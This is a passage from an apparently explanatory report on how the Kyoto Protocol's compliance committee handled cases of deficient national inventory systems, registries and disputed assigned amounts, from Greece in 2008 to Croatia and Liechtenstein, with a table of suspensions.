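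According to Wiser, developing countries had wanted a right of appeal so that the branch would not be entirely independent of governments. But a country could appeal only decisions about its emissions target, so it could not appeal a finding that concerned only its reporting, even one that stopped it from trading. It could send written comments within 45 days, and the committee had to include them in its annual report.

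Governments also disagreed about whether any of the consequences were legally binding. Article 18 requires an amendment to the Protocol for procedures "entailing binding consequences", and Japan, Russia and Australia had long resisted such consequences. In 2005, governments adopted the whole procedure by an ordinary decision and agreed to consider Saudi Arabia's proposed amendment by December 2007. They were still discussing it after that date, and in December 2012 a draft conclusion in the UNFCCC's *Amendment of the Kyoto Protocol in respect of procedures and mechanisms* (2012) recommended closing the matter without an amendment.

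An amendment would have given the consequences a firmer legal basis, but only for countries that ratified it. Wiser thought environmental groups shouldn't worry too much about the legal basis, because there was no realistic way to force a country that exceeded its target to make up the excess. A country could also leave the treaty, as Canada did.

The dispute over whether penalties were legally binding mattered less for reporting failures. UNFCCC decision 2/CMP.1 made compliance with the reporting rules a condition of taking part in the mechanisms and made the enforcement branch responsible for checking compliance. A suspension withdrew permission to use a shared trading system with a central log, so it could take effect even if the country denied that it was legally binding. The plans and the deduction for excess emissions needed much more cooperation from the country.

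### What the facilitative branch did

Kyoto also had a facilitative branch, which could give advice, make recommendations and help a country find money or technical assistance. It had to consider the circumstances of each case, which the enforcement branch's mandate did not require.

The facilitative branch's specific mandate on inventories and national systems covered only the time before the first commitment period, which began on 1 January 2008, when countries' yearly figures started to count towards their limits. Until then, its mandate overlapped with the enforcement branch's. The question about Greece reached the committee on 31 December 2007, the last day of the overlap, and the bureau gave it to the enforcement branch eight days later. From 2008, the facilitative branch could still give early warning that a country might miss its emissions target, but a country that needed help with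 reporting had to rely on the branch's general duty to advise or on a referral from the enforcement branch.

Wiser noted that the negotiators had concentrated on the enforcement branch and left the facilitative branch without specific procedures. The later rules of procedure contain a single rule for the facilitative branch, which allows a dialogue with the country concerned but sets no deadlines. The branch also had no fund of its own. Russia and other formerly communist countries wanted financial help through it, but developing countries feared that this would be at their expense. Under the compromise, the branch could help any country look for money, but only from sources other than those set up for developing countries.

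Much of the facilitative branch's recorded work was general, such as a workshop on reporting and review, whose conclusions appear in the committee's 2008 report. By September 2025 the branch had held 28 meetings, compared with 42 for the enforcement branch, and had finished analysing the last annual review reports, according to UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025). The committee that handles compliance with the Paris Agreement, a later climate treaty, arranged to hear from the branch's members about how they had done that analysis. None of this shows whether the branch's help improved any country's inventory.

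Some missing reports fit neither approach. By October 2008, Luxembourg was almost three years late with a periodic report on its climate policies, which also had to contain information under Article 7, paragraph 2, of the Protocol. The enforcement branch's mandate covered paragraphs 1 and 4 of that article, but not paragraph 2. The Kyoto parties had expressed concern, and the Compliance Committee had expressed "increasing concern" in its UNFCCC report for 2008, but Luxembourg still had not submitted its report.

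## Greece, Bulgaria and other countries with deficient inventory systems

Between 2008 and 2011, the enforcement branch barred Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania from Kyoto trading because of defects in their national inventory systems. Each time, it had to judge whether an office that had worked badly now worked well. This was hard to do in 15 weeks because the best evidence is an inventory that the office has produced and outside reviewers have checked, and a full review took most of a year.

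### Greece changes its inventory team during a review

An outside contractor did the technical work on Greece's inventory until 2007. The environment ministry took over the work in the first half of that year and had given part of it to another contractor by the beginning of 2008, according to the UNFCCC's final decision on Greece. The ministry kept overall responsibility throughout.

The first change happened while an expert review team was checking Greece's initial report. The reviewers couldn't tell who was now responsible for which tasks, or whether the old team had passed on what it knew. They also had no chance to meet the new staff and judge their competence. Meanwhile, Greece submitted its inventory for 2005 more than seven months late, on 23 November 2007 instead of 15 April.

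The review team therefore raised a question of implementation about whether Greece could maintain its arrangements, staff them competently and deliver on time. It did not concern any particular emissions figure.

On 22 January 2008, the branch voted nine to none to take up the question. It then invited four experts, two of whom had been on the review team. According to the UNFCCC's annual report for 2008, the branch asked them what "capacity for timely performance" meant, how to measure it, and whether all review teams applied the same standards. These questions suggest that the branch had little guidance for its first case.

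At the hearing in March, Greece explained how it had divided responsibilities in its new system. The branch acknowledged the progress, but the second change of team raised the same doubts as the first. The experts advised that reviewers would have to visit Greece again and examine an inventory from the new system. On 6 March, the branch adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance by consensus.

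Greece sent a further submission on 8 April and then delivered its next inventory on time. On 17 April, two days after the inventory was due, the branch confirmed its finding by eight votes to one. It wrote that delivering the inventory on time "by itself does not demonstrate compliance".

The rule Greece had broken required it to maintain an office that could produce a sound inventory every year. Submitting a report on time showed only that the office had met one deadline. Reviewers had not yet checked the figures, and the report did not show whether the office would cope with another change of contractor.

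René Lefeber cast the vote against, though he had joined the consensus on the preliminary finding six weeks earlier. The decision does not give his reason. Members did not agree until October 2008 that a dissenter could add an explanation to a meeting report, and the committee's annual report for that year contains none from Lefeber. He may have thought Greece's new submission or its punctual inventory was enough, but that is a guess.

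The branch gave Greece three months to write a plan for keeping its national system working through future changes of team. It also required another visit by reviewers, together with a review of an inventory produced by the new system. In the meantime, Greece could not take part in trading or the project mechanisms.

Greece submitted its plan on 16 July. The branch sent it back on 7 October because it lacked the information needed to assess it. Ten days later, a favourable report on the reviewers' new visit appeared. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) reports that the reviewers had spoken at length to the relevant staff and found that the old team had finished handing over its data. Ministry staff would work with the contractor throughout its five-year contract, deputies would cover for people who left, and the ministry would keep its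 own archive.

On 27 October, Greece sent a revised plan and asked for its eligibility back. The branch agreed on 13 November, almost seven months after the final decision.

### Canada and the date that counted

Canada's case began in April 2008, three days before the Greek ruling. Canada had no national registry for its Kyoto units when reviewers visited, and it still had no registry connected to the central log when their report appeared on 11 April. Canada blamed its procurement procedures, which it had started only in July 2007, after announcing a new climate plan.

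By the hearing on 14 June, Canada had set up the registry. An independent assessment that came out two days earlier rated it "sufficiently compliant", with minor limitations that Canada still had to fix before using it. Canada did not expect to start live operations until the end of 2008 or the beginning of 2009, but the branch decided on 15 June not to proceed further.

The enforcement branch concluded that the state of Canada's registry had put the country in non-compliance on the day the review report appeared, but that by the day of the decision there was enough evidence to avoid a finding of non-compliance.

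Canada welcomed the result but objected to the wording. It argued that the rules required the branch to determine whether a country "is" in compliance and gave it no mandate to say whether the country "was" in compliance in the past. Canada asked the branch to delete the first conclusion and rewrite the second. The branch's chair had a message sent to Canada saying that the case was closed but that Canada could have its objections annexed to the annual report, which Canada did.

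The branch used the same two steps in the later cases. It first decided whether the country was in breach when the reviewers finished their report, and then whether the country had since shown that the problem was resolved. A country lost its eligibility only if it failed the second step, so eligibility depended on what it had shown by the time of the ruling. Canada's legal objection therefore made little practical difference, although a government may well care about an official statement that it once broke the rules.

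This rule helped Canada more than Greece because a registry is much easier to test than a national system. A registry is software, so an assessor can run standard tests on it before a hearing. For a national system, the branch wanted reviewers to visit the office and check an inventory the system had produced, which could not happen within 15 weeks unless a review was already under way. Two countries that fixed their defects equally quickly could therefore fare differently if outsiders took longer to confirm one of the repairs.

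### Bulgaria repairs its system and still loses its eligibility

Reviewers visited Bulgaria from 28 September to 3 October 2009 and found that its inventory fell short on all five quality standards, including transparency and accuracy. They also thought that Bulgaria's institutions and staff could not plan and prepare an inventory properly, according to the UNFCCC's final decision on Bulgaria. At a hearing on 10 May 2010, Bulgaria acknowledged that it had too little money and too few people working on the inventory.

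EurActiv's *Bulgaria Suspended from CO2 Emissions Trading* (2010) reported that only one employee of the environment agency dealt with the yearly reports. She was on maternity leave when the reviewers came, and the agency had to call her into the office. The environment minister, Nona Karadzhova, blamed the "criminal inaction" of the previous government.

Her predecessor, Dzhevdet Chakarov, replied that nobody had questioned the consistency of the reports during his term. This is hard to reconcile with the branch's decision, which mentions two earlier review reports that called for substantial improvements. The first dates from May 2008, when Chakarov's government was still in office.

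The branch adopted a preliminary finding on 12 May 2010 and confirmed it on 28 June, both times by consensus. EurActiv reported that Bulgaria had expected 250 million euros in revenue from the scheme that year and had earmarked 500 million euros of such revenue for measures against the economic crisis. Poland had reportedly received 10 euros a unit in 2008. At that price, Bulgaria would have had to sell 25 million units, about 8 per cent of its estimated surplus, to raise 250 million euros.

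Karadzhova also expected the suspension to hurt more than 130 Bulgarian companies in the European Union's own emissions trading scheme. The European Commission thought the effect would be limited. The companies could still trade EU allowances, but nobody could deliver allowances into or out of the Bulgarian registry until the suspension ended.

In written comments on the final decision, Bulgaria (2010) complained that the branch had not taken into account its work to fix its inventory system. Bulgaria had sent a work plan in November 2009 and an update in February 2010, described its new arrangements at the hearing in May, and presented a detailed plan for each sector in June. It argued that the ruling still rested mainly on what reviewers had seen the previous autumn. It called for more time between the preliminary finding and the final decision, so that a country could show enough progress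 to change the outcome.

The first part of this complaint was unfair. The branch did discuss the repairs and was "impressed" by Bulgaria's commitment, but it noted that Bulgaria had not fully carried out the repairs. The complaint about time was stronger. Only 47 days passed between the preliminary finding and the final decision, and the branch said it needed another visit by reviewers to assess compliance. The reviewers came in October, so nothing Bulgaria did in May or June could have met that condition.

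Bulgaria also objected to a forecast in the preliminary finding. The experts had advised that significant improvements would not be evident until the review of the inventory due in 2011, which implied a suspension of well over a year. The branch kept the forecast but added that Bulgaria could apply for reinstatement whenever it chose.

The experts were too pessimistic. In October 2010, reviewers examined Bulgaria's 2010 inventory and concluded that the national system now performed its required functions. A government ordinance on organising the inventory had taken effect on 21 September, less than two weeks before they arrived. Their report appeared on 29 November, and Bulgaria applied for reinstatement on 2 December.

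Some members of the branch had doubts, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2011). Bulgaria had resubmitted parts of its inventory many times before, during and after the visit, and its system relied heavily on consultants on short contracts. The reviewers answered that the new calculations had made the inventory more reliable and that Bulgaria's quick responses showed the system was working better. The country promised to hire the same consultants for another two years. The branch restored Bulgaria's eligibility on 4 February 2011.

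### Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania report on their forests

The branch suspended three more countries in 2011, all after reviews of inventories submitted in 2010. These were the first inventories to cover a year of the commitment period, and countries had to report on the forests and other land that counted towards their targets. They had to identify this land and show that they had not counted any of it twice. They also had to cover five stores of carbon: living plants above ground, roots, litter, dead wood and soil. A country could leave out a store only if it showed that the store was not a net source of emissions.

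**Romania.** Romania reported that forest management offset 23.4 per cent of its total emissions, so an error there could distort its whole account. Reviewers found that its method did not reflect Romanian conditions, used insufficient data and left out several carbon stores. Elsewhere in the inventory, Romania used overly simple methods for most of its key sources and omitted many smaller sources for which standard methods existed, according to the UNFCCC's final decision on Romania.

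Romania argued that the procedure had violated due process, equal treatment and proportionality. The branch replied that its rules already embodied these principles, for example by attaching different consequences to different kinds of breach. It also said that Romania should have raised some of its factual objections earlier, when commenting on the reviewers' draft. The final decision came on 27 August 2011.

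**Ukraine.** Reviewers listed six functions that Ukraine's national system did not perform. It did not collect enough data, apply the right methods, deliver its inventory on time, give reviewers full access to its archive or answer all their questions. The most serious weakness was its land data, according to the UNFCCC's final decision on Ukraine. Ukraine said the economic crisis had delayed research funding and it had left out some sources to concentrate its resources on others.

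Reviewers were due to visit Ukraine from 10 to 15 October 2011. Ukraine asked the branch to wait for their first impressions, but the branch refused and confirmed its finding on 12 October, during the visit. The reviewers later reported that Ukraine had demonstrated that week that its national system was performing its functions. Their report came out in January 2012, and the branch restored Ukraine's eligibility on 9 March. If the branch had been able to wait a few days for the reviewers' conclusions, it might not have needed to suspend Ukraine.

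**Lithuania.** Lithuania had similar problems with data, methods and deadlines, and could not identify all the land it had to report on. It told the branch that it had redesigned its system and begun operating under new legal and institutional arrangements in July 2011. The branch accepted that Lithuania had solved some of the problems and had good plans for the rest, but decided that its system did not meet the guidelines because it had not yet carried out those plans. The final decision came on 21 December 2011, according to the UNFCCC.

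The reviews took too long in all three cases. Reviewers did most of their work in September 2010, but the secretariat did not receive the questions of implementation until May 2011 for Romania, June for Ukraine and September for Lithuania. The branch therefore ruled on Lithuania 15 months after the reviewers had met to examine its inventory, when the country already had a new system.

Ukraine and Lithuania both complained about the delay. The branch told Ukraine that the conduct of the review was outside its mandate, and told Lithuania that delays were neither an excuse nor a mitigating factor. This was consistent with the rules, since Lithuania still had defects on the day of the ruling. But a country could lose time and money because of slow reviewers and have no remedy.

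All three countries also asked the enforcement branch to refer their cases to the facilitative branch. The rules allowed this "where appropriate" but did not define the term. The enforcement branch now decided that a referral was not appropriate while a country had an unresolved problem with a mandatory requirement for its national system. But reviewers could list a question of implementation only if there was such a problem, so a country could get a referral only after it had solved the problem and no longer needed one.

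In earlier reports, reviewers had repeatedly asked Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania for improvements that the countries did not make. The facilitative branch might have helped them at that stage, but the reviewers had raised no question of implementation.

### When a defect counted as cured

Romania and Lithuania applied to get their eligibility back, and the branch considered both requests at a meeting in Bonn in July 2012. New reviews of both countries had raised no questions of implementation. The branch restored Romania's eligibility on 13 July and rejected Lithuania's request the next day.

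Reviewers still had many recommendations for Romania, particularly on transparency and quality control, but the experts told the branch that these were aimed at further improvement and that Romania already met the mandatory requirements. The experts also saw Romania's ability to produce missing data quickly during the review as a sign that the system worked, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X concerning the request for reinstatement* (2012) on Romania.

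Lithuania still fell short of mandatory requirements. It could not identify all the relevant land back to 1990 or show that it had not counted any of it twice, and its hydrofluorocarbon estimates and archive were incomplete. The experts thought Lithuania had made significant further improvements since the review, but they had done only a preliminary reading of its newest inventory and wanted to visit before saying more. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X concerning the request for reinstatement* (2012) therefore left Lithuania's suspension in place.

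This time the reviewers moved quickly. They spent two days in Lithuania at the end of September, concentrating on the problems in the case, and left the full inventory review to another visit the following week. Their report of 11 October confirmed that Lithuania could now identify the land and had a proper archive. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X concerning reinstatement* (2012) records that the branch restored Lithuania's eligibility on 24 October. A short visit limited to the disputed points might have spared other countries months of suspension.

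A defect counted as cured once reviewers had examined an inventory from the repaired system and the branch was satisfied that the system met every mandatory requirement. Reporting on time was not enough for Greece, and Bulgaria and Lithuania needed more than a good plan. However, countries could regain eligibility before completing every measure they had promised, as Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania did.

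Ukraine had promised a computerised map database to track changes in land use. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012) on Ukraine explains why the branch did not wait for it. Ukraine had chosen to account for its land at the end of the commitment period, so it would not need the database until then. In the meantime, it could use other sources as long as they were consistent with one another.

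The review reports did not always distinguish clearly between mandatory requirements and recommended improvements. Reviewers wrote that Ukraine's inventory was "generally in line" with the guidelines and that Lithuania's national system "generally" met the requirements, but only one of the two countries got its eligibility back. In Bulgaria's case, the branch had already complained that the report did not explain why some unresolved problems had not led to a question of implementation. It said that differing interpretations of the rule revealed systemic issues that needed urgent attention.

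The enforcement branch invited members of each country's review team to explain their views before it restored eligibility to Bulgaria, Ukraine, Romania and Lithuania. It postponed its decision on Ukraine by a month to hear them. This made the decisions better informed, but it also meant that a country's return to the carbon market could depend on how two or three experts answered questions at a meeting.

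### Later cases and how long suspensions lasted

Ukraine came before the branch again in 2016. According to the UNFCCC (2020), the branch declared it in non-compliance on 7 September, and Ukraine submitted a plan in December. This was again a reporting case, because the branch required the plan under the rule for faulty national systems, inventories or accounting.

Reviewers of Monaco's 2017 submission found significant delays in its inventory reports and took them as a sign that its national system was not working properly, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database on environmental treaties. According to a UNFCCC information note, Monaco did not ask for a hearing or send a written defence before the preliminary finding, though it followed the meeting over a web link. The branch adopted the preliminary finding on 30 May 2018 and confirmed it on 30 August.

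Monaco's plan followed in October, and the branch assessed it in November, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision on resolution of the questions of implementation* (2021) came more than two years later, on 8 February 2021, even though the case concerned a late report from one of the smallest countries in the treaty.

Kazakhstan's case was the dispute over the adjustment to its coking coal emissions.

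The table lists these cases with the others that came before the branch. "Referred" is the date the Compliance Committee received the question or, for Slovakia and Monaco, the date the secretariat received it.

| Country | Defect | Referred | Final finding | Eligibility restored | Months suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system disrupted by changes of team | 31 Dec 2007 | 17 Apr 2008 | 13 Nov 2008 | 6.9 |
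| Canada | No national registry | 14 Apr 2008 | None; branch dropped the case on 15 June 2008 | Not suspended | 0 |
| Croatia | Disputed calculation of its baseline | See next section | See next section | See next section | See next section |
| Bulgaria | Too few staff, weak institutions, poor inventory | 10 Mar 2010 | 28 June 2010 | 4 Feb 2011 | 7.3 |
| Romania | Wrong methods, missing data, poor forest accounts | 12 May 2011 | 27 Aug 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10.5 |
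| Ukraine (first case) | Missing data, poor land accounts, unanswered questions | 6 June 2011 | 12 Oct 2011 | 9 Mar 2012 | 4.9 |
| Lithuania | Missing data, unidentified land areas | 8 Sept 2011 | 21 Dec 2011 | 24 Oct 2012 | 10.1 |
| Slovakia | National system partly impaired; disputed adjustments | 8 May 2012 | 17 Aug 2012 | Not suspended | 0 |
| Ukraine (second case) | Breach of reporting rules | 2016 | 7 Sept 2016 | Not established | Not established |
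| Monaco | Inventory reports significantly late | 23 Mar 2018 | 30 Aug 2018 | Decision on resolution 8 Feb 2021 | Not established |
| Kazakhstan | Disputed adjustment for coking coal | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Liechtenstein | Missed administrative deadline | See next section | See next section | See next section | See next section |

Five countries lost their eligibility between 2008 and 2011 because of deficiencies in their national systems. The branch took 104 to 128 days to reach a final decision in these cases. The suspensions then lasted almost eight months on average, about twice as long as the proceedings.

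The length of a suspension is a poor measure of how serious the defect was. Ukraine had one of the longest lists of faults but the shortest suspension, because reviewers were in the country in the week of the ruling. Romania applied for reinstatement in March 2012 and waited until July for a decision. Lithuania's suspension lasted three months longer than it might have because the enforcement branch wanted a second visit.

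### Whether anyone looked for deliberate misreporting

In its decisions on Greece, Canada, Bulgaria, Romania and Lithuania, and in Ukraine's first case, the branch did not find that a government had misreported on purpose, and it did not investigate whether one had. Its lists of questions for experts in the Greek and Canadian cases cover what the rules required, what was wrong and how to fix it. The branch also asked whether Greece's problems were related to its administrative laws and regulations, but it did not ask in either case whether the government had acted deliberately.

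Intent came up once, when Ukraine told the UNFCCC's enforcement branch that a long delay in giving reviewers some confidential data was due to miscommunication and that it had not meant to withhold anything. The branch noted this explanation without accepting or rejecting it.

Most of the problems reviewers found look like the result of understaffing. Bulgaria reportedly left its whole inventory to one employee, which a government trying to deceive its trading partners would be unlikely to do. Ukraine, Romania and Bulgaria also had far more units than they could sell, so they had little to gain from hiding a few million tonnes of emissions.

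Still, the branch's silence does not show that every error was honest. The branch did not work out whether the errors favoured the countries that made them. The answer would have been useful in Romania's case, because a country that overstates how much carbon its forests absorb can claim units it has not earned. The branch also had few independent sources. No environmental group or international organisation submitted information in any of these six cases, so members heard only from the reviewers, other experts and the government concerned.

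## Croatia's disputed baseline and Liechtenstein's missed deadline

The enforcement branch also ruled against two countries whose inventories were in reasonable order. Croatia calculated its assigned amount using a decision that its reviewers believed did not apply under the Kyoto Protocol. Liechtenstein had enough Kyoto units to cover its emissions but did not retire them in time. Neither country concealed this. Croatia set out its calculation in its initial report, and Liechtenstein reported on schedule that it had retired no units.

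### Why Croatia added 3.5 million tonnes to its base year

In 1990, Croatia was part of Yugoslavia, whose republics shared a single electricity system. Planners put power stations close to coal mines, none of which were in Croatia, so Croatia invested in stations in other republics. Fossil-fuelled plants in Croatia supplied only 27 per cent of the electricity it used in 1990, according to the UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010).

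Croatia became independent in 1991, and its inventory did not include emissions from power plants outside its borders. Its 1990 figure was therefore low for the amount of electricity it used, and a limit based on that figure would be tight if Croatia later generated more power at home. Croatia argued that using any other past year as the baseline would not have solved the problem.

Croatia took the matter to the parties to the climate convention, the UNFCCC. Article 4, paragraph 6, of the Convention allows formerly communist countries some flexibility but does not specify what kind. Croatia wanted a 1990 level of 39.4 million tonnes, according to the UNFCCC's *Draft conclusions proposed by the Chair* (2002). In November 2006, the parties adopted decision 7/CP.12, which let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes to the 31.7 million in its inventory. The total of 35.2 million was about 4 million less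 than it had asked for.

Croatia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in April 2007, according to its written submission to the enforcement branch (Croatia (2009) also gives its target there as 95 per cent of the 1990 level). When it submitted its initial report in August 2008, it included the extra 3.5 million tonnes in its base year. UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Croatia* (2009) gives the assigned amount with and without them, after corrections to the inventory:

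with the addition: (31,321,790 + 3,500,000) × 0.95 × 5 = 165,403,503 tonnes

without it: 31,321,790 × 0.95 × 5 = 148,778,503 tonnes

The difference of 16,625,000 units would have raised Croatia's limit by 11 per cent. At the Polish price of 10 euros a unit, the units would have been worth about 166 million euros.

Croatia said that the addition would under no circumstances leave it with a surplus. That was true only if its emissions kept growing. In 2006 it emitted 30.6 million tonnes, and five years at that level would have come to 152.9 million, about 4 million above the lower limit but 12.5 million below the higher one. Croatia's emissions had risen by 18 per cent since 2000, so it had some reason to expect to need the addition.

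### What the reviewers could and could not settle

Reviewers visited Zagreb in October 2008. They thought Croatia's national system could perform its required functions, and they commended its legal and institutional arrangements.

The reviewers also found several ordinary errors. Croatia had estimated nitrous oxide emissions from its only nitric acid factory using a standard factor of 9 kilograms per tonne of acid, although a measurement at the factory gave 7.8. It had estimated its 1990 emissions of hydrofluorocarbons by projecting later imports backwards, but similar countries nearby had not used these gases in 1990. Croatia corrected these and other figures during the review. The corrections lowered its base-year emissions by 1.2 million tonnes and its assigned amount by 5.7 million units.

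The reviewers therefore recommended no adjustments, and none of these errors became a question of implementation. Croatia gave up 5.7 million units over faulty estimates without any finding against it. The 3.5 million tonnes were different because no better measurement could resolve the disagreement. The reviewers thought the addition broke the Protocol's rules, but stressed that their assessment was only technical and that they could not address matters outside their mandate.

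They listed two questions of implementation. One was about the assigned amount, and the other about the commitment period reserve, a minimum stock of units that a country could not sell. Croatia had calculated its reserve from the higher assigned amount, so the answer to the first question also settled the second.

### Croatia's argument and the branch's answer

Croatia and the branch agreed that the Convention's parties could grant flexibility and had granted it to Croatia, but disagreed about whether that flexibility also applied to Croatia's Kyoto target.

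Croatia argued that the Convention and the Kyoto Protocol belong together. The Protocol's preamble refers to the Convention's objective, and governments had negotiated the Protocol because they considered the commitments in Article 4, paragraph 2, of the Convention inadequate. Decision 7/CP.12 gave Croatia its extra tonnes for those same commitments, so Croatia concluded that the tonnes should also count towards the Protocol's stronger commitments.

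The branch replied that the Convention's parties and the Kyoto parties were separate decision-making bodies, even though every Kyoto party also belonged to the Convention. According to the UNFCCC's final decision on Croatia, the branch found nothing in the Protocol or in the Kyoto parties' decisions that applied decision 7/CP.12 to Kyoto targets. The wording of decision 7/CP.12 supports the branch's view, because it allows the addition for commitments under the Convention and does not mention the Protocol.

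**The Protocol recognises flexibility granted earlier under the Convention.** Under Article 3, paragraph 5, a formerly communist country whose base year was established under decision 9/CP.2, which the Convention's parties adopted in 1996, had to use that year. Croatia argued that the decision on its own baseline built on decision 9/CP.2, which did not limit flexibility to choosing a different year.

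The branch read the paragraph more narrowly. Decision 9/CP.2 had set base years for Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania, and any other country that wanted a different historical year had to ask the Kyoto parties to accept it. Neither route allowed a country to keep 1990 as its base year and add tonnes to that year's emissions. The next paragraph of Article 3 offered other kinds of flexibility, but not for emissions targets.

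This was the strongest part of the branch's reasoning. Reviewers can check the emissions of another historical year against statistics, but they cannot check the 3.5 million tonnes that way, because governments adopted a figure that Croatia itself called a "rough estimation".

Croatia argued that other countries had received the same treatment. Its best example was Slovenia. In 1998, after governments had adopted the Protocol, the Convention's parties let Slovenia use 1986 as its base year. Slovenia was not one of the four countries in decision 9/CP.2, but according to Croatia, nobody had required it to get the Kyoto parties' approval. Croatia also cited a 2001 decision that let Iceland leave up to 1.6 million tonnes a year of emissions from large industrial projects out of its total.

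The branch answered that neither decision had added tonnes to a base year. It said it had not been asked to decide whether those decisions applied under Kyoto, and that it had no mandate to rule on whether the review guidelines treated countries equally.

The comparison with Iceland was weak, because the 2001 decision explicitly refers to Kyoto's first commitment period and to assigned amounts. The branch did not really answer the point about Slovenia, which also seems to have needed the Kyoto parties' approval under the branch's own reading of Article 3. But if reviewers had been too lenient with Slovenia, that would not have made Croatia's calculation correct, and Slovenia had at least asked for a different base year, which the Protocol allowed for.

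Croatia argued that the result would be absurd without the addition, because its limit would reflect its electricity demand in 1974. It said it had made decision 7/CP.12 a precondition for ratifying the Protocol, and that the decision was meaningless if it did not apply to the first commitment period. The branch acknowledged that the Kyoto parties had never dealt with the effects of Yugoslavia's break-up on Croatia, but said that it could not do so itself and that Croatia might wish to raise the matter with them.

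The branch adopted its preliminary finding by consensus on 13 October 2009. On 26 November, 91 days after the committee received the questions, the branch confirmed the finding by nine votes to none, with Oleg Shamanov abstaining. Croatia was suspended and had to submit a plan.

### The appeal and the letter that ended the case

Croatia appealed on 14 January 2010. It had to show a denial of due process, but mostly repeated its arguments about how to interpret the treaties.

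Croatia made two procedural complaints. The first was that the branch had relied on a remark by the European Union's delegation without explaining its significance or giving Croatia a chance to respond in writing. The delegation had said in 2006, just after the Convention's parties adopted decision 7/CP.12, that Croatia could not use the decision for its Kyoto target. The second complaint was that Tuomas Kuokkanen, an alternate member of the branch, had a conflict of interest because he had belonged to that delegation. The branch's records list him among those who discussed the preliminary finding, but not among those who adopted it or worked on the final decision.

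The Kyoto parties took up the appeal in Cancún at the end of 2010 but did not finish considering it. According to a UNFCCC draft decision, the secretariat prepared a technical paper on the procedure and law for appeals, which suggests governments were unsure how to handle one.

The branch's ruling remained in force during Croatia's appeal. Croatia's plan was due on 2 March 2010, but six days later Croatia announced that it would not submit one while the appeal was pending. The branch could do little about this. In September it asked the full Compliance Committee to tell the Kyoto parties about the missing plan, according to UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012).

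On 21 June 2011, Croatia's government decided to drop the appeal, and its letter reached the secretariat on 4 August. UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) reproduces the letter, which gives no reason. The European Union, which Croatia was then negotiating to join, had opposed Croatia's reading of decision 7/CP.12 from the start. This may have influenced the government, but that is a guess.

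Croatia's plan, submitted on 11 November, was simply to withdraw its disagreement with the reviewers. At the branch's suggestion, Croatia wrote to the secretariat in December to accept the reviewers' figures. The secretariat updated its database on 30 December, and the branch restored Croatia's eligibility on 8 February 2012, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee.

Croatia was ineligible for 26.4 months, two and a half times as long as Romania, which had serious faults throughout its inventory. The length of the suspension depended on how long Croatia maintained its legal position.

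### Whether good faith should have excused Croatia

Croatia had a good case for leniency. It had asked other governments for permission to raise its base-year emissions figure, and they had adopted the decision by acclamation. It then showed its calculation openly, so no hidden error misled anyone into buying units. The branch said Croatia did "not yet" meet the eligibility requirements, because it had no properly recorded assigned amount. The ruling therefore kept Croatia out of a market it had not entered, and buyers faced little risk.

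However, the EU delegation had warned Croatia about five months before Croatia ratified the Protocol. Croatia could have asked the Kyoto parties for a decision of their own before relying on the extra tonnes, or at least after the reviewers objected.

Letting a country keep a figure because it sincerely believes in it also causes problems. Each additional unit allows another tonne of emissions, whatever the country believed. If sincerity were enough, governments would have a reason to look for favourable readings of the rules, and the branch would have to judge whether they believed those readings.

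Croatia's good faith is a better argument against suspending it from trading than against correcting its assigned amount. The branch could have set the amount at 148.8 million tonnes and let Croatia trade on that basis while it appealed. The rules already treated disputed adjustments in much the same way, as in Slovakia's case, but not legal disputes over an assigned amount.

Croatia had also predicted that it could not meet its target without the addition. The branch never considered a case against Croatia for exceeding its limit, so the country evidently covered its emissions with the lower assigned amount, possibly by also buying units abroad.

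### Liechtenstein retires nothing

Liechtenstein's case came at the end of the second commitment period. Its target was to keep average emissions 16 per cent below the 1990 level. These are its figures in UNFCCC's *Report on the review of the report upon expiration of the additional period* (2024):

| Item | Tonnes or units |
|---|---|
| Assigned amount for the eight years | 1,556,044 |
| Emissions | 1,558,777 |
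| Units in its accounts on 10 September 2023 | 1,825,933 |
| Units retired | 0 |

Liechtenstein had emitted 2,733 tonnes more than its assigned amount, or about 0.2 per cent. But it also had 314,004 units from projects abroad, so it had 267,156 more units than it needed. To comply, it only had to move 1,558,777 units into its retirement account by 9 September 2023.

Liechtenstein did not retire the units by the deadline, and said so in its final report on 24 October. During the review the following February, it explained that changes to the national registry system had caused the delay. It was ready to retire the units as soon as the system allowed this again. The reviewers listed a question of implementation because they had to compare emissions with the units in the retirement account, not with those the country held.

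The committee's bureau gave the question to the enforcement branch on 24 May 2024. Liechtenstein did not request a hearing or send a written defence before the preliminary finding on 31 October, but its representative attended a branch meeting and repeated the offer to retire the units.

In January 2025, Liechtenstein gave a fuller explanation, citing gaps in leadership and knowledge, trouble accessing the registry, and weak administrative oversight. Its *Action plan to address non-compliance with the Kyoto Protocol (Second Commitment Period)* (2025) adds that the post of registry administrator had been vacant for more than five months, so the previous administrator had not handed over to a successor. The new staff could not log on to the registry and wrongly assumed that somebody had already retired the units.

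The two explanations are compatible. The first, a change of software, might look like bad luck. The later one is much more useful because it shows that knowledge of a treaty obligation depended on one official. Greece's inventory office had shown a similar weakness in 2007.

On 4 February 2025, the branch found that Liechtenstein had breached the emissions commitment itself. The UNFCCC's final decision acknowledges that the country held enough units, but this did not change the finding. The branch ordered a compliance action plan, a bar on selling units and the deduction for excess emissions.

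Liechtenstein could no longer repair the breach on its own, because the central log did not accept retirements after the deadline. The plan it submitted in May included written procedures, registry access for several people, twice as many staff for climate work, and exchanges with other small states such as Monaco. It had already regained access to its registry and improved its oversight by the end of 2023, more than a year before the final decision.

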